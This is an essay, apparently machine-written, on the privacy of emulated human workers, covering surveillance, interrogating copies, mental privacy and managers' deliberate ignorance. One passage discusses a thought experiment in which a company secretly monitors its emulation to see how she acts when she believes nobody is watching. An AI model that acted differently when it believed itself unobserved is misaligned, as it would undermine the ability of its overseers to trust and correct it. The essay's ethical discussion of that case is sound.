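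The company could charge her for the restoration. New York's law lets insurers charge more for people with risky hobbies, as long as the higher premium reflects a real difference in cost. A similar rule would let Mara's employer bill her for storage and a few minutes of computing, but not fine her $500 to discourage her from climbing. If she prefers duelling, her opponent's consent matters too, and each of them must be able to stop the duel. Her willingness to fall off cliffs doesn't give the owner permission to delete her at will, because she agreed to a risk she had chosen, with a saved state from which she could be restored.

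The last case is a spur near the end of her hour. She has reconciled the ledger by 9:50 and will end at 10:00. She has no more work for a hangover to spoil and no long-term health to protect. The company therefore has almost no reason to control how she spends her last ten minutes, though it can still stop her from sending the client's accounts to a newspaper.

LoadBear describes what his copies do when they have agreed to end and have time left over. Those who can send a message try to leave last words or ideas for the others. Of those who can't, some remove all their mental safeguards and stimulate themselves into pure pleasure until the time runs out, while others put on their favourite scenery and music and try to end with some dignity. So few have had time to do either that nobody knows why a copy chooses one or the other.

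A spur in this position is easy to exploit. If a member of staff offers her another hour of life in return for sex, she may well agree, because she will otherwise end in ten minutes. The offer is no better than the owner's advances to Mara. She may also find that she doesn't want to end. Reason's reviewer doubts that spurs would accept their fate as calmly as Hanson expects, since each is fully aware and has her own identity, though he admits that they would have little time to rebel. If she asks to go on, the company should pause and store her, as it should any spur who changes her mind.

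Removing her mental safeguards would ordinarily be a drastic step that required long thought, and she has only ten minutes. If she is certain to end, removing them can't do her much lasting harm. But if someone may restart her one day, she could wake up with the damage. The company should save her state before she removes them, and anyone who restarts her should use that copy.

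## What privacy protects for the worker

Even if the company accepts that it may not tell Mara how to spend her evenings, it can still watch her. Nobody stops her from singing in the bath, writing bad poetry or telling her sister what she thinks of her manager, but her manager can read a transcript in the morning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* describes informational, local and decisional privacy. Informational privacy is control over what others know about you. Local privacy is protection from being watched or overheard in a place, usually a home. Decisional privacy is the freedom to make certain choices without interference. The US Supreme Court relied on it in 1965 to overturn the convictions of two people who had advised married couples about contraception. Europeans usually call decisional privacy personal freedom. Mara defends it when she insists on playing cards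 with Tomas.

A human tenant's front door helps to protect all three, but Mara's can't. Even if the company let her do whatever she likes and never looked inside her flat, it could still learn from her call records that she rings a recruitment agency every Thursday.

Information can be private without being secret. A patient's diagnosis is still private when several doctors and nurses know it. So the company can't argue that Mara has nothing left to protect because Tomas already knows, or because its servers have to process everything she says.

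### Four reasons to want it

A 1975 issue of the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* carried papers on privacy by Judith Jarvis Thomson, Thomas Scanlon and James Rachels. Jeffrey Reiman replied to them the following year in *Privacy, intimacy, and personhood*.

Rachels argued that we need privacy to have different relationships with different people. Santa Clara University's *Why we care about privacy* contrasts what someone tells a spouse with what she would discuss with an employer. If an outsider is always in the room, two close friends have to treat him as a friend too or treat each other as acquaintances. If her manager is listening, Mara must either let him hear what she would say to Tomas in private or talk to Tomas as she would in front of her manager. Malloggi (2017) objects that Rachels may overestimate how far social norms determine which behaviour suits each relationship. The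 objection is fair for emulations, who may have no settled norms for meeting a second copy of an old boyfriend. But Rachels's main argument requires only that people can choose whom to let in.

Reiman thought Rachels had misunderstood intimacy. Patients tell a psychoanalyst things they would hesitate to tell a lover, but this doesn't make the analyst an intimate. He saw privacy as a social practice by which other people show someone that her life belongs to her. He drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on prisons and asylums, where constant exposure wears down an inmate's sense of being a separate person. Reiman's account also covers people with no relationships to protect, such as a spur who has an hour to live and may never speak to anybody. She has the same reason to want privacy as everyone else, whereas Rachels's account gives her little.

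Stanley Benn argued in 1971 that anyone who deliberately watches a person in secret fails to respect her as someone who makes choices. Someone who knows she is being watched can decide how to behave in front of her audience, but a hidden watcher takes that decision away by making her wrong about what she is doing. If Mara thinks she is singing to herself while her manager secretly listens, he fails to respect her even if she would have sung anyway. Benn objected less to a camera that everyone knows about, although he noted that people under scrutiny start to see themselves through the watcher's eyes.

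Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy as information moving according to the norms of the setting it came from. A doctor may describe a patient's rash to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. This definition is useful for emulations because a data centre has to process everything its residents see and hear. Nissenbaum could accept that and still object if the data centre forwarded Mara's conversations to her manager. However, emulations have no settled norms yet, and if companies build monitoring into the first virtual flats, it will soon become the norm. Nissenbaum does let us criticise a norm for failing to serve the purposes of its setting, and people can't do much of what homes are for while an employer listens.

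### Five ways to learn about an evening

The company can watch the flat directly. It can draw the room from any angle, and Mara will never find a lens.

An owner can read a worker's activity logs, which record when she opened a door, whom she called and what she was reading. The logs may not show what she said, but a forty-minute call to a recruiter every Thursday strongly suggests that she is looking for another job.

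Whoever controls the machine that runs an emulated worker can read the state of her brain. The machine already holds the numbers, but working out what they mean is hard. Signs that she is asleep, frightened or drunk would probably be readable long before the sentences she is thinking. Reading her brain state could eventually reveal thoughts she decided against and never expressed.

A company can rerun an emulated worker's evening. Suppose it saved the state of a worker named Mara at six on Friday and recorded everything that reached her afterwards, including any random numbers the program used. Feeding the same inputs to the saved state would reproduce the evening, so the company could watch it a year later even if nobody watched it at the time. If some of the inputs are missing, the rerun diverges from what happened and shows only what she might have done. In both cases, a conscious person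 lives through the rerun, believing that it is Friday and that she has the night off.

Finally, the company can start a copy of Mara and ask it.

None of the four philosophers wrote about emulations. The table applies their arguments to these cases.

| | Would Rachels object? | Would Reiman? | Would Benn? | Would Nissenbaum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the flat | Yes | Yes | If she doesn't know | Yes |
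| Reading logs | If they show whom she sees | If they are detailed enough to follow her life | If she doesn't know | If they go beyond the people who keep the machine running |
| Reading her brain state | Yes | Yes, most of all | If she doesn't know | Yes |
| Rerunning an evening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questioning a copy | Yes | Yes | If Mara doesn't know | Yes |

The company can't easily avoid Benn's objection to a rerun by giving notice. It can announce a camera or publish its logging policy, but if it tells the Mara in the rerun that it is a rerun, she will behave differently and it will no longer be one. At most, the company could get her agreement before the original evening began, but then she would have to spend every evening wondering whether it was the real one.

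Access to logs is the easiest to defend. A technician checking why Mara's kitchen crashed needs to know what was running in it. Under Nissenbaum's test, he may look at the logs but may not mention what he sees to her manager at lunch.

### Questioning a copy

On Thursday Mara's manager asks whether she is looking for another job, and she says she would rather not discuss it. That night he starts a copy of her from the state the company saved just after their conversation, and he asks the copy the same question.

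The copy knows everything Mara knew, but her position is much worse. Mara could refuse and go home, but the copy has no home, and none of her friends knows she exists. The manager tells her that she will end when the interview does unless she is helpful. If she still refuses, he can delete her, start another copy and tell that one that Mara confessed this morning. He might also question several copies separately and compare their stories, as the police do with suspects. That would help less than he might hope, because copies started from the same state could easily invent the same lie.

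The manager breaches Mara's privacy, although nobody has spoken to her or touched the instance asleep in her flat. He has learned something about her that she refused to tell him, and she may lose a promotion over it. He also breaches the copy's privacy. The plan was the copy's too until he started her, and he is forcing his way into her memories. The recruiter and anyone else who confided in Mara have a smaller complaint.

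A copy's privacy matters even if she won't be around tomorrow to feel embarrassed. We think a hospital patient's privacy matters in the last hour of her life, and in the copy's case the manager chose the hour. If he deletes her afterwards, that is worse than prying. Bradley and Saad regard the deleted copies of Emma, the emulation in their thought experiment, as distinct persons, and they think the company plausibly wrongs each of them by destroying her.

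Suppose he makes no threats and promises to keep her running whatever she says. She is fed up with the company and willingly tells him that Mara has an interview on Tuesday. It is her memory, so perhaps she can do as she likes with it. An identical twin may have her own genome sequenced and publish it, even though this reveals a great deal about her sister.

But the copy is revealing facts that are still true of Mara. Only Mara has an interview on Tuesday. The copy has nothing to lose by mentioning it, and the manager created the copy because she would be easier to persuade than Mara was. When two clients share a lawyer, American courts generally let either client waive confidentiality for what concerns only herself, but not on the other's behalf. By that rule, the copy can consent to the manager's learning about her own feelings, but not to his learning Mara's plans.

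Mara may agree to reveal her own secret, but she can't agree to an interrogation on behalf of her copy, who is a separate person. The manager therefore needs consent from both of them. If Mara is willing to give hers, he could simply ask her the question, so questioning a copy is mainly useful when she has refused to answer.

A worker's old saved states have at least one innocent use. Mara may have forgotten where she filed a receipt three years ago, but a copy started from a state saved that week would remember. If Mara suggests running the copy, the copy doesn't mind, and someone has a home ready for the copy afterwards, it is hard to see who has been wronged.

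### Secrets from before the split

Some copies go on to live separate lives. Suppose Mara agreed two years ago to let the company copy her. The other instance now calls herself Maud and works for a different client. Both remember the same childhood, first kiss and passwords.

Maud wants to write a memoir. Human siblings also write about childhoods they shared, and their brothers and sisters grumble about it. But Maud can publish what Mara thought at fourteen and never told anyone, which a sibling couldn't have seen. Mara may hate this, but the thoughts are just as much Maud's, and a veto would let Mara stop Maud from telling the story of her own life.

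Maud ought to ask Mara before giving the company their passwords, the one thing that terrifies them both, or a reliable way of talking either of them into overtime, because these give the company power over Mara. Mara can protect herself a little by changing her passwords whenever someone tells her she has been copied. She can also change her plans, so what Maud knows about them will be out of date within months, but she can't do much about the fear.

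Before the split, Mara could have promised that no copy of hers would give an owner private information about another copy without asking that copy first. Both instances would remember making the promise, so it would bind them much better than a form their original signed years earlier. But it wouldn't bind the company, which made no promise, and the copy in the plain room may break hers if he frightens her enough.

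Copying also affects people who confided in the worker. Tomas told his secret to one person, and now two people know it. If a firm makes a thousand copies of Noel, each copy knows everything his friends told him. Suppose each copy has one chance in a thousand of letting a particular secret slip in a given year. If the copies behave independently, the chance that at least one reveals it that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Noel should probably warn his friends before he agrees to be copied.

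### A right to mental privacy

Lawyers and neuroscientists already disagree about whether thoughts need a legal right of their own. The Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, proposes a right to mental privacy. It wants any data obtained by measuring neural activity to be kept private, deleted if the person requests it, and sold only under strict regulation. In 2021 Chile's government proposed constitutional reforms to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it.

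Critics of these proposals ask why the method of getting the information should matter. A company that infers someone's depression from her typing speed and late-night searches has learned the same thing as a company with a brain scanner. The ethicist Marcello Ienca separates mental privacy, which covers information about a person's mind however anyone gets it, from neuroprivacy, which covers only brain data. Many neuroethicists think new brain-based human rights are unnecessary, though existing rights may need reinterpretation and some new laws. The European Convention on Human Rights already protects private life and freedom of thought.

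A right limited to brain data would be a poor fit for Mara. If "neural" means made of living cells, the right doesn't cover her at all. If it includes emulated neurons, the right covers nearly everything the data centre stores about her, including the crash report on her kitchen. Neither definition would cover a manager who questions a copy of her, because he only listens to what the copy says and doesn't measure anyone's brain.

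The case for a special right is mostly practical. An inspector can find out whether a firm owns software for decoding brain states, but will struggle to establish whether a manager has made an improper inference. Brain reading also removes a defence that other methods leave in place, since Mara can keep a straight face but can't hide her brain state. Anyone defending a rule that ignores method also has to explain why a colleague may guess from her face that she is sad. The law could state the right without mentioning any method, then ban particular methods outright, such as decoding her brain state or starting a copy of her to get round a refusal.

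### What monitoring does to human workers

In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 independent samples of monitored workers and experimental subjects. They measured each relationship with a correlation, r, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 if they move together perfectly.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
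|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or wasting the firm's resources | 0.09 |

These effects are small. If a firm monitors half its staff and stress follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 means that about 54 per cent of the monitored workers would be more stressed than the firm's median worker, compared with about 46 per cent of the others. The result for performance is more awkward for employers, because better performance is the usual reason they give for monitoring. Siegel and colleagues had predicted an improvement.

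The effects of monitoring vary around these averages. Performance targets and feedback may make the effects on workers worse, and laboratory studies probably understate what happens in real jobs. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for just five minutes. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive, and that monitoring without a stated purpose was not associated with higher performance. Individual studies still disagree. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China at two points in time and linked monitoring to better performance, partly because monitoring was associated with greater confidence.

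Interviews give a better idea of what the stress is like. For *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2025) analysed 200 Reddit posts about monitoring at work and interviewed ten people who had experienced it. A supervisor told one man in India that the company's software recorded the websites he visited and took a screenshot every ten minutes. He learned from YouTube that it could also record his mouse, keyboard and idle time, and then from colleagues that he had to stay above 85 per cent "productivity", a score nobody had explained to him. A marketing coordinator in Mexico stopped the clock whenever she went to the bathroom and made up the minutes later. One of her colleagues clicked at random on the screen after finishing her work.

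Another interviewee had taught English online under software that counted her smiles, and she thought its judgments were unfair. She had also worked as an operations manager, tracking her drivers by GPS without telling them because she thought that knowing would make them anxious. Sum and colleagues found that not being told about monitoring also made workers anxious. They acknowledge that their recruitment notice, which asked for people with experience of "surveillance", may have attracted those with complaints.

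Emulated workers would start with human reactions, so it is reasonable to guess that monitoring would cause them some stress, but how much is unknown. Most of the monitored people in these studies could go home and close the door, or resign, as one interviewee did, and nobody could rerun their time off. A firm could also copy only the people who least mind being watched, and a later survey of its workers might then find no stress. Rachels and Reiman could still object to watching them, since neither based his argument on job satisfaction surveys.

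### Whether privacy is something separate

Thomson opened her 1975 paper by remarking that nobody "seems to have any very clear idea" what the right to privacy is, and she concluded that it is only a cluster of other rights. If a neighbour uses an X-ray device to look at a picture in my safe, he violates my property rights, which include keeping what I own out of sight. If he eavesdrops on me, he violates my right over my own person. Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy* explains that she recognised rights against certain ways of finding out a fact, such as torture or the X-ray device, and rights against certain uses of that fact. On its reading, we have a right to privacy because we have these other rights, not the other way round.

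Property rights won't help Mara, since the company owns her safe, her walls and the machine that runs her brain, so she would have to rely on her right over her own person. That right probably protects her against anyone who reads her brain state, but it protects her less well against someone who questions a copy of her. If the manager threatens the copy, he violates the copy's right over her person, not Mara's, since Mara is asleep. If he gives the copy tea and she chats happily, it isn't clear that he violates anyone's right. Yet Mara still seems to have a complaint. Thomson could answer that starting a copy without Mara's permission violates Mara's right over her person. That is a good answer unless Mara had agreed to be copied, say for a day's work on a ledger. Then Thomson would have to add a right that no one use Mara's copies to find out what she won't tell them, and that looks very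 much like a right to privacy.

Scanlon's reply to Thomson suits emulations better. He denied that we have a general right not to be looked at, because such a right would make it hard to walk down a street. But we have an interest in being free from certain intrusions, and societies protect it by agreeing on zones where people can act without being "continually alert for possible observers, listeners, etc." Pomona College's *Scanlon on privacy* adds that ownership doesn't necessarily settle where these zones are, so Mara's flat can be one even though the company owns it. Scanlon's zones are places, however, and the same notes point out that someone can worry about publication without worrying about being observed. Mara's complaint about the copy is similar, because nobody looked into her flat.

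Thomson agreed that torture and spying with X-ray devices were wrong, but she disagreed with the others about why.

### Nothing to hide

An innocent worker can still have reason to object, though the company might deny it. A column in American Libraries argues this on the grounds that the different relationships Rachels describes are innocent too. Mara isn't ashamed of her poems, but she doesn't want to discuss them with someone who approves her leave.

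Mara may also have reason to worry about what others know about her even if she has done nothing wrong. In 1983 Germany's constitutional court ruled that people who can't tell what others know about them may lose the freedom to make their own plans. If Mara doesn't know whether her manager has heard about her interview on Tuesday, she can't decide how to answer when he asks what she is doing that day.

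The legal scholar Richard Posner made a more careful version of the company's argument. He thought people often conceal facts about themselves to mislead others for gain, and saw no reason for the law to help them. On this view, Mara's silence about the interview deceives the company about how long she will stay. But the company hasn't told her whether it plans to replace her with copies of Noel, and it would call those plans confidential. Posner also made an exception for information that loses its value when others can see it, such as a letter of recommendation that the student may read. Mara's conversations with her sister fit this exception quite well, since she would stop being frank if she thought the company had access to them.

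### If she never finds out

All of this may seem irrelevant if Mara never learns that the company is listening. She sings as happily as before and speaks freely to Tomas, so it isn't obvious how the company has harmed her.

Bradley and Saad discuss the case of Emma, whose maker, the company OpenMind, wants to know how she thinks and acts when she believes nobody is watching. OpenMind has to monitor her secretly, so she can't consent to it. If it later trained her to agree, her agreement would rest on deception and brainwashing. Bradley and Saad conclude that OpenMind probably wrongs her in the same way an extreme totalitarian state would wrong its citizens by constantly recording their actions and thoughts.

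This argument relies mostly on the comparison with a police state, but part of what is bad about living in one is that people know about the police, and Emma usually doesn't know she is being tested. Benn's account covers her case, because OpenMind's tests work only if she is mistaken about her situation, and OpenMind keeps her mistaken so that it can use the choices she makes. Bradley and Saad also allow that someone can be wronged without being harmed, for example when another person takes an unjustified risk with her life and no harm results. OpenMind can at least say that it is trying to prevent a catastrophe. Mara's company can't say that, and it can check her bookkeeping by looking at the books.

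A strict hedonist, who thinks that only experiences can be good or bad for anyone, will not accept Benn's argument. If the watching never affects how Mara feels, the hedonist can object only to the risk that it will. But most people would say that a landlord who hides a camera in a tenant's bathroom wrongs her on the first day, even if nobody ever finds it.

The defence is especially dangerous for emulations because an owner can make sure a worker doesn't know she is being watched. The company could tell Mara about the cameras, listen to her object and then restore her to the state she was in before the conversation. If her ignorance made the watching harmless, the company could make it harmless again by restoring her each time she found out.

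The company also cannot promise that she will never be affected. Her manager may pass her over for promotion because of something he heard, and she will think her work was the reason. The recordings and saved states will still exist after he leaves, and a later owner may have better tools for reading them.

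## What privacy protects for the observer

On Monday morning Mara's manager receives a complete record of her week, because somebody at head office has switched on full logging. He has to write her appraisal by Friday. The file covers all 168 hours, of which she worked fifty, and watching the whole of it in office hours would take him more than four weeks. He hasn't opened it yet. Among much else, it contains:

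- 1,140 ledger entries with four mistakes, three of which she found and corrected herself
- an impression of her manager that makes Tomas cry with laughter
- two nights with Tomas
- an hour on Wednesday night when she lies awake, frightened of deletion
- her weekly call to the recruitment agency
- a remark to her sister that the night supervisor restarts a spur, again and again, until she agrees to skip her break

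Only the ledger entries belong in an appraisal. He could read the rest without anyone finding out, but he has reasons of his own not to.

### Looking away

The sociologist Erving Goffman noticed that strangers in cities work quite hard to ignore one another. *On Doing Being a Stranger* (2005) describes the routine he set out in *Behavior in Public Places* (1963). Two people walking towards each other on a pavement exchange a glance, look down as they get close, and look up again only as they pass. The glance is open enough not to seem hostile and short enough not to invite a conversation. Goffman called this civil inattention. Kádár and House (2020) point out in *Interactional Rituals* that passengers on a crowded bus are expected to pretend they haven't noticed the person in the next seat. Looking away also protects the person who does it. Bergmann and Peräkylä connect civil inattention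 with how people avoid unwanted involvement in public.

Mara's manager can't fully offer her the courtesy of civil inattention. It begins with a glance that lets the other person see that she has been noticed and that the observer means to leave her alone. Mara can't see her manager reading a log, so the closest he can come is to leave the file closed and tell her he has done so.

Thomas Nagel's essay *Concealment and Exposure* (1998) extends the idea to people who know a good deal about each other. In one of his examples, a critic who has just published a hostile review meets the book's author at a party, and the two talk stiffly about real estate. Nagel thinks such manners keep disruptive feelings "unacknowledged and therefore out of play". Everyone at the party knows there is plenty of envy, boredom and lust in the room. But once somebody mentions a particular case, the others have to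 respond, and there may be no response they can all accept. He also discusses Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*, in which a wife shows her husband that she knows about his affair by letting him see a broken bowl. They never discuss it, and Nagel doubts that their intimacy would survive if they did.

This reticence helps both sides. If Mara sees her manager walk past while she is imitating him, they can both pretend it didn't happen, so he doesn't have to be offended and she doesn't have to apologise.

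The file is different because only the manager would know he had watched it. In *The Structure of Open Secrets*, the philosopher Sam Berstler explains that norms of non-acknowledgment govern knowledge that people already share: each knows the fact, knows that the other knows it, and so on. If the manager has watched the impression and Mara doesn't know he has, his silence is just concealment, and she goes on dealing with him believing he has never seen it. Nagel's argument is therefore a guide to how the manager should handle things he and Mara both know, and it gives him a reason not to collect knowledge that he would have to hide from her.

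A post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias is less favorable to reticence, arguing that most of the conflicts Nagel wants to avoid come from other social norms. The wife in the novel has to be discreet because people expect a betrayed spouse to react strongly in public. Privacy lets people endorse a strict norm without applying it to themselves and their friends, and because they expect to escape it, they don't mind making it stricter. The post concedes that privacy may also soften norms that have become too strict. In an office, this would mean that managers can keep absurd rules as long as nobody checks whether people follow them. If full logging exposed this, it might be better to scrap the rules than to turn off the logs.

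### Rules nobody quite keeps

Several sociologists have argued that some ignorance helps a group function. Moore and Tumin (1949), in *Some social functions of ignorance*, held that it can protect privileged positions, support traditional values and keep competition fair. Colleagues who don't know one another's pay, for example, have less to resent. These functions explain why ignorance lasts, but they don't show that it is good, since protecting a privileged position mostly benefits whoever holds it.

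In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Robert Merton argued that every group leaves its members some leeway, because nobody can meet all the requirements of a role all the time. He thought that full observation by superiors would remove this leeway and make the pressure to conform unbearable. Suppose a company's manual tells accountants to check every total twice, but they all skip the second check when the software has already done it. A manager who sees this has to enforce a pointless rule or knowingly let his staff break it, while one who doesn't see it can judge the accounts by whether they are right.

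Heinrich Popitz, a German sociologist, went further in 1968, claiming that a society that uncovered every breach of its norms would ruin those norms. Opp sets out the argument in *The Beneficial and Unintended Consequences of False Beliefs about Norm Violation*. At first, people accept a useful norm, believe that hardly anyone breaks it, and seldom have to punish anyone. When they learn that breaches are common, more people start to break the norm, fewer accept it, and punishing offenders becomes more burdensome. Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut distinguish two ways this could happen in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*. People may decide that punishment is less likely than they thought, or they may be willing to comply only if others do.

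Say the company forbids private calls during working hours, and its twenty accountants assume that only one of them breaks the rule. Full logs show that eighteen do. If the company publishes this, the other two will probably start making private calls too. If only the manager knows, the rule survives among the staff, but he must either punish eighteen people or let them all off.

Opp doubts that this works for every norm. He argues that the norm against sexual abuse by clergy grew stronger when people learned in 2009 and 2010 how widespread the abuse was, and that their earlier ignorance had only harmed the victims. He thinks the effect of learning about violations depends on how useful people consider the norm. Popitz's argument may therefore give the manager a reason not to count private calls, but it gives him no reason to avoid finding out whether a supervisor mistreats spurs.

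### What opening the file would cost him

Watching other people can be distressing in itself. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported on content moderators in Kenya who had reviewed violent and sexual material for Facebook. A psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, assessed 144 of them and classed 81 per cent as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder. All 144 had volunteered for assessment and were suing Facebook's parent company and the contractor that employed them, so the figure can't be taken as a rate for moderators in general.

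Nothing in Mara's week resembles that material, but her manager would face unwanted intimacy. He would know what she says to Tomas in bed and how she sounds when she is frightened, and then he would have to discuss depreciation with her at nine. He might well feel ashamed, and he couldn't apologise without telling her what he had seen.

The file would also make his appraisal worse. He may resent the impression, or think less of an accountant who is looking for another job, even if he means to ignore both. Kornhauser, in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, notes that courts tell juries to disregard inadmissible testimony, but that trying to ignore information doesn't fully remove its effects. Researchers therefore keep doctors from knowing which patients receive the real drug, and some orchestras hold auditions behind a screen. The manager can't solve the problem by raising Mara's mark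 a little, because he doesn't know how much his irritation has lowered it, and raising it too much would be unfair to her colleagues.

More information can make a judgment fairer. If he knew that Mara's only uncorrected mistake came the morning after her sleepless night, he might excuse it. But he can ask her about the mistake, and she can decide how much to explain.

Some knowledge obliges the person who has it to act. The manager has no decision to make about Mara's job search until he opens the file. Then he must either warn the company or keep the information from his employer. Ribbonfarm's *Cooperative Ignorance* (2015) makes a similar point, drawing on the philosopher David Velleman. Someone invited to dinner by a dull colleague can accept and be bored or decline and feel guilty, but can't go back to not having been asked. Similarly, if the manager is biological, he can't be restored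 to his state on Sunday.

In Krzysztof Kieślowski's film *Three Colours: Red* (1994), a retired judge listens to his neighbours' telephone calls. As The Point recounts, a young woman named Valentine discovers this and overhears one neighbour talking to his male lover. The judge dares her to tell the man. She goes to his house, sees his wife and then his daughter, who is also listening in on the call, and can't do it. She had wanted to stop the spying, but now she is keeping two secrets from the family.

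The manager would have a much more serious duty to report the remark about the spur, even though Mara said it in confidence and the night supervisor may guess who talked. He can't excuse himself by saying he was only looking for her mistakes.

Finally, unchecked watching may give the watcher bad habits. For *The Maximum Surveillance Society* (1999), Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong spent nearly 600 hours in three British CCTV control rooms, recording whom the operators chose to follow and why. They judged about one in ten cases of operators following a woman to be voyeuristic. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency told a senator that he knew of twelve proven cases since 2003 of deliberate misuse of the agency's signals intelligence powers. One employee had searched for six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access.

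Neither source shows that watching changed anyone. The researchers did not know the operators before they took the job, and a man who misuses a system on his first day hasn't had time to form a habit. Both sources do show that some people will use such access for their own ends even in a supervised job. A manager watching a worker's bedroom alone is less supervised than those people were.

A decent manager could change in more ordinary ways. If he can look up how Mara is feeling, he may stop asking her, and then she has no say in what he learns. Seeing his staff's lapses may also make him more careless himself. After a month of watching accountants skip checks, for example, he might start rounding up his own expenses. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, which includes workplace evidence, examines cases in which people who see someone break one norm become less careful about a different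 one.

### Ignorance that pays

Most of this reasoning serves the company's interests. An owner who makes money from exhausted spurs would welcome a rule that looking at them is bad manners, because he could forbid his managers to open the files, praise their discretion, and collect the profits with a clear conscience. The workers need somebody to see what is happening to them far more than he needs protection from embarrassment. Many of them can't complain. A spur who has been restarted forty times remembers none of the first thirty-nine, so the log may be the only evidence she has.

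People do use ignorance in this way. Hertwig and Engel, in *Homo Ignorans*, define deliberate ignorance as the conscious choice not to seek or use knowledge, and argue that it has important functions. One of these functions is selfish. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), let subjects choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When subjects knew that taking $6 would leave a stranger with $1 instead of $5, 74 per cent took the $5. In another version, the stranger's payments were hidden, and there was an even chance that taking $6 would do the stranger no harm. Subjects could click a button to reveal the payments for free, but 44 per cent never did. Some may have been incurious rather than greedy, but the effect on the stranger is the same.

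The film *The Assistant*, which Berstler discusses, makes the objection harder to dismiss. Jane, who works for a powerful film producer, tells a human resources officer that her boss has hired a young woman in order to have sex with her. The officer pretends not to understand and warns Jane about her job, but as she leaves he assures her that she isn't the boss's type, revealing that he has known all along. The convention that preserves the marriage in *The Golden Bowl* here protects a predator, as it can whenever the person who benefits from silence has power over the person harmed.

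The law doesn't always accept ignorance as an excuse. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car across the Mexican border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He had noticed the compartment but hadn't looked inside. The court upheld his conviction for knowingly importing the drug. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court set two requirements for willful blindness: a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

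Mara's manager doesn't meet these requirements when he leaves the file shut, because he has no particular reason to think it contains evidence of abuse. He would meet them if a spur had told him at work that something was wrong at night and he had then asked head office to stop sending him files. The owner is harder to catch, because if he arranges matters so that no suspicion reaches him, he may never believe that any particular abuse is probable.

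Holly Smith's paper *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) deals with him better. She discusses a doctor who harms a premature baby with too much oxygen because he hasn't kept up with the medical journals. He does what he thinks best when he treats the baby, so any blame has to go back to his earlier failure to read, which she calls a benighting act. Philosophers disagree about whether he is also to blame for the harm, or only for not reading. The owner of a data centre commits a benighting act when he sets up a business that nobody inspects. He knows that people with unchecked power over others sometimes abuse it, and this is enough to give him a duty to find out. Alexander Sarch argues in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) that whether wilful ignorance is as bad as knowledge depends on how badly the person failed in a duty to inform himself. A manager who avoids hearing about Mara's love life hasn't failed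 in any such duty.

The objection therefore succeeds against an owner who wants nobody to look. The manager's embarrassment and the fairness of his appraisal are reasons why he should not be the one to look.

### Letting somebody else look

A company can have someone who doesn't manage the workers check for abuse. Kornhauser's discussion of drug trials suggests how. The person who designs a trial decides that the doctors won't know who gets the drug. A rule that Mara's manager didn't make and can't lift at will could keep him ignorant in the same way, while an inspector reads whatever the check requires.

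The inspector shouldn't be too trusting. *Does ignorance promote norm compliance?* (Groeber and Rauhut, 2009) challenges Popitz with a mathematical model in which people decide whether to break a norm and an inspector decides how hard to look. A person breaks the norm if the benefit is greater than the expected punishment, the trouble of hiding it and the guilt combined. Suppose the night supervisor gains 10 by cheating spurs of their breaks, would lose 50 if caught, and loses 1 to the trouble of hiding it and 2 to guilt. With a 20 per cent chance of being caught, he expects to end up 3 worse off (10 − 10 − 1 − 2), so he behaves. If the inspector thinks there is little to find and makes half the effort, the chance might fall to 10 per cent. The supervisor would then expect to end up 2 better off, so he would cheat the spurs of their breaks.

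In the model, more suspicious inspectors always reduce the total number of violations. Groeber and Rauhut conclude that ignorance may help when members of a group enforce their own norms, but does harm when the enforcers are outsiders rewarded for each offender they catch. The model assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent person. A real inspector with a bonus for every catch would have a reason to see abuse where there was none, and to search Mara's evenings for it.

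Even if the inspector doesn't manage the workers, someone other than the owner has to appoint and pay her. The officer in *The Assistant* didn't manage Jane, but he worked for the same producer she did. An inspector whom the owner can dismiss may learn to overlook as much as he did.

The inspector also takes on the burdens that the manager avoids. She may see dreadful things, she will sometimes have to act on them, and she could become as nosy as the worst camera operators. Limiting her task would reduce these burdens. To check whether supervisors restart spurs who refuse, she needs to know when supervisors loaded saved states, and spurs need a way to reach her. She doesn't need pictures of anyone's bedroom for that. Some owners may prefer an inspector who forgets what she has seen.

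She should tell the manager only what he has to act on. If she tells him that she examined Mara's file and found nothing he needs to know, he will wonder what she did find. He also can't stop listening just because she exists. If a spur complains to him in the corridor, he has to pass it on.

In Mara's case, the manager sends the file back unopened and asks for the ledgers. The inspector checks when saved states were loaded and finds that the night supervisor started the same spur forty-one times between two and three in the morning. On Friday the manager writes that Mara made four mistakes in 1,140 entries and caught three of them, and he recommends her for a rise. He has heard that the night shift has a new supervisor, but he doesn't know why.

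## What an owner may learn about private activities

Mara's manager returned her file unopened, but the recordings will still exist when he is replaced, and his successor may look at them. A company that runs emulated workers needs a rule about what it may find out, how it may do so, and who may see the results. European judges developed such a rule for human employees in a case about an office chat account.

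The European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) concerned Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest. His employer asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions, and company rules banned personal use of office computers. For nine days in July 2007, the company recorded his messages as he sent them. When it asked why he was using Messenger for private purposes, he replied in writing that he used it only for work. Later that day the company showed him forty-five pages of messages to and from his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate, and it then dismissed him. He told the Court that all his colleagues had been able to see the pages because the office had only one printer, but the Court did not find this proven.

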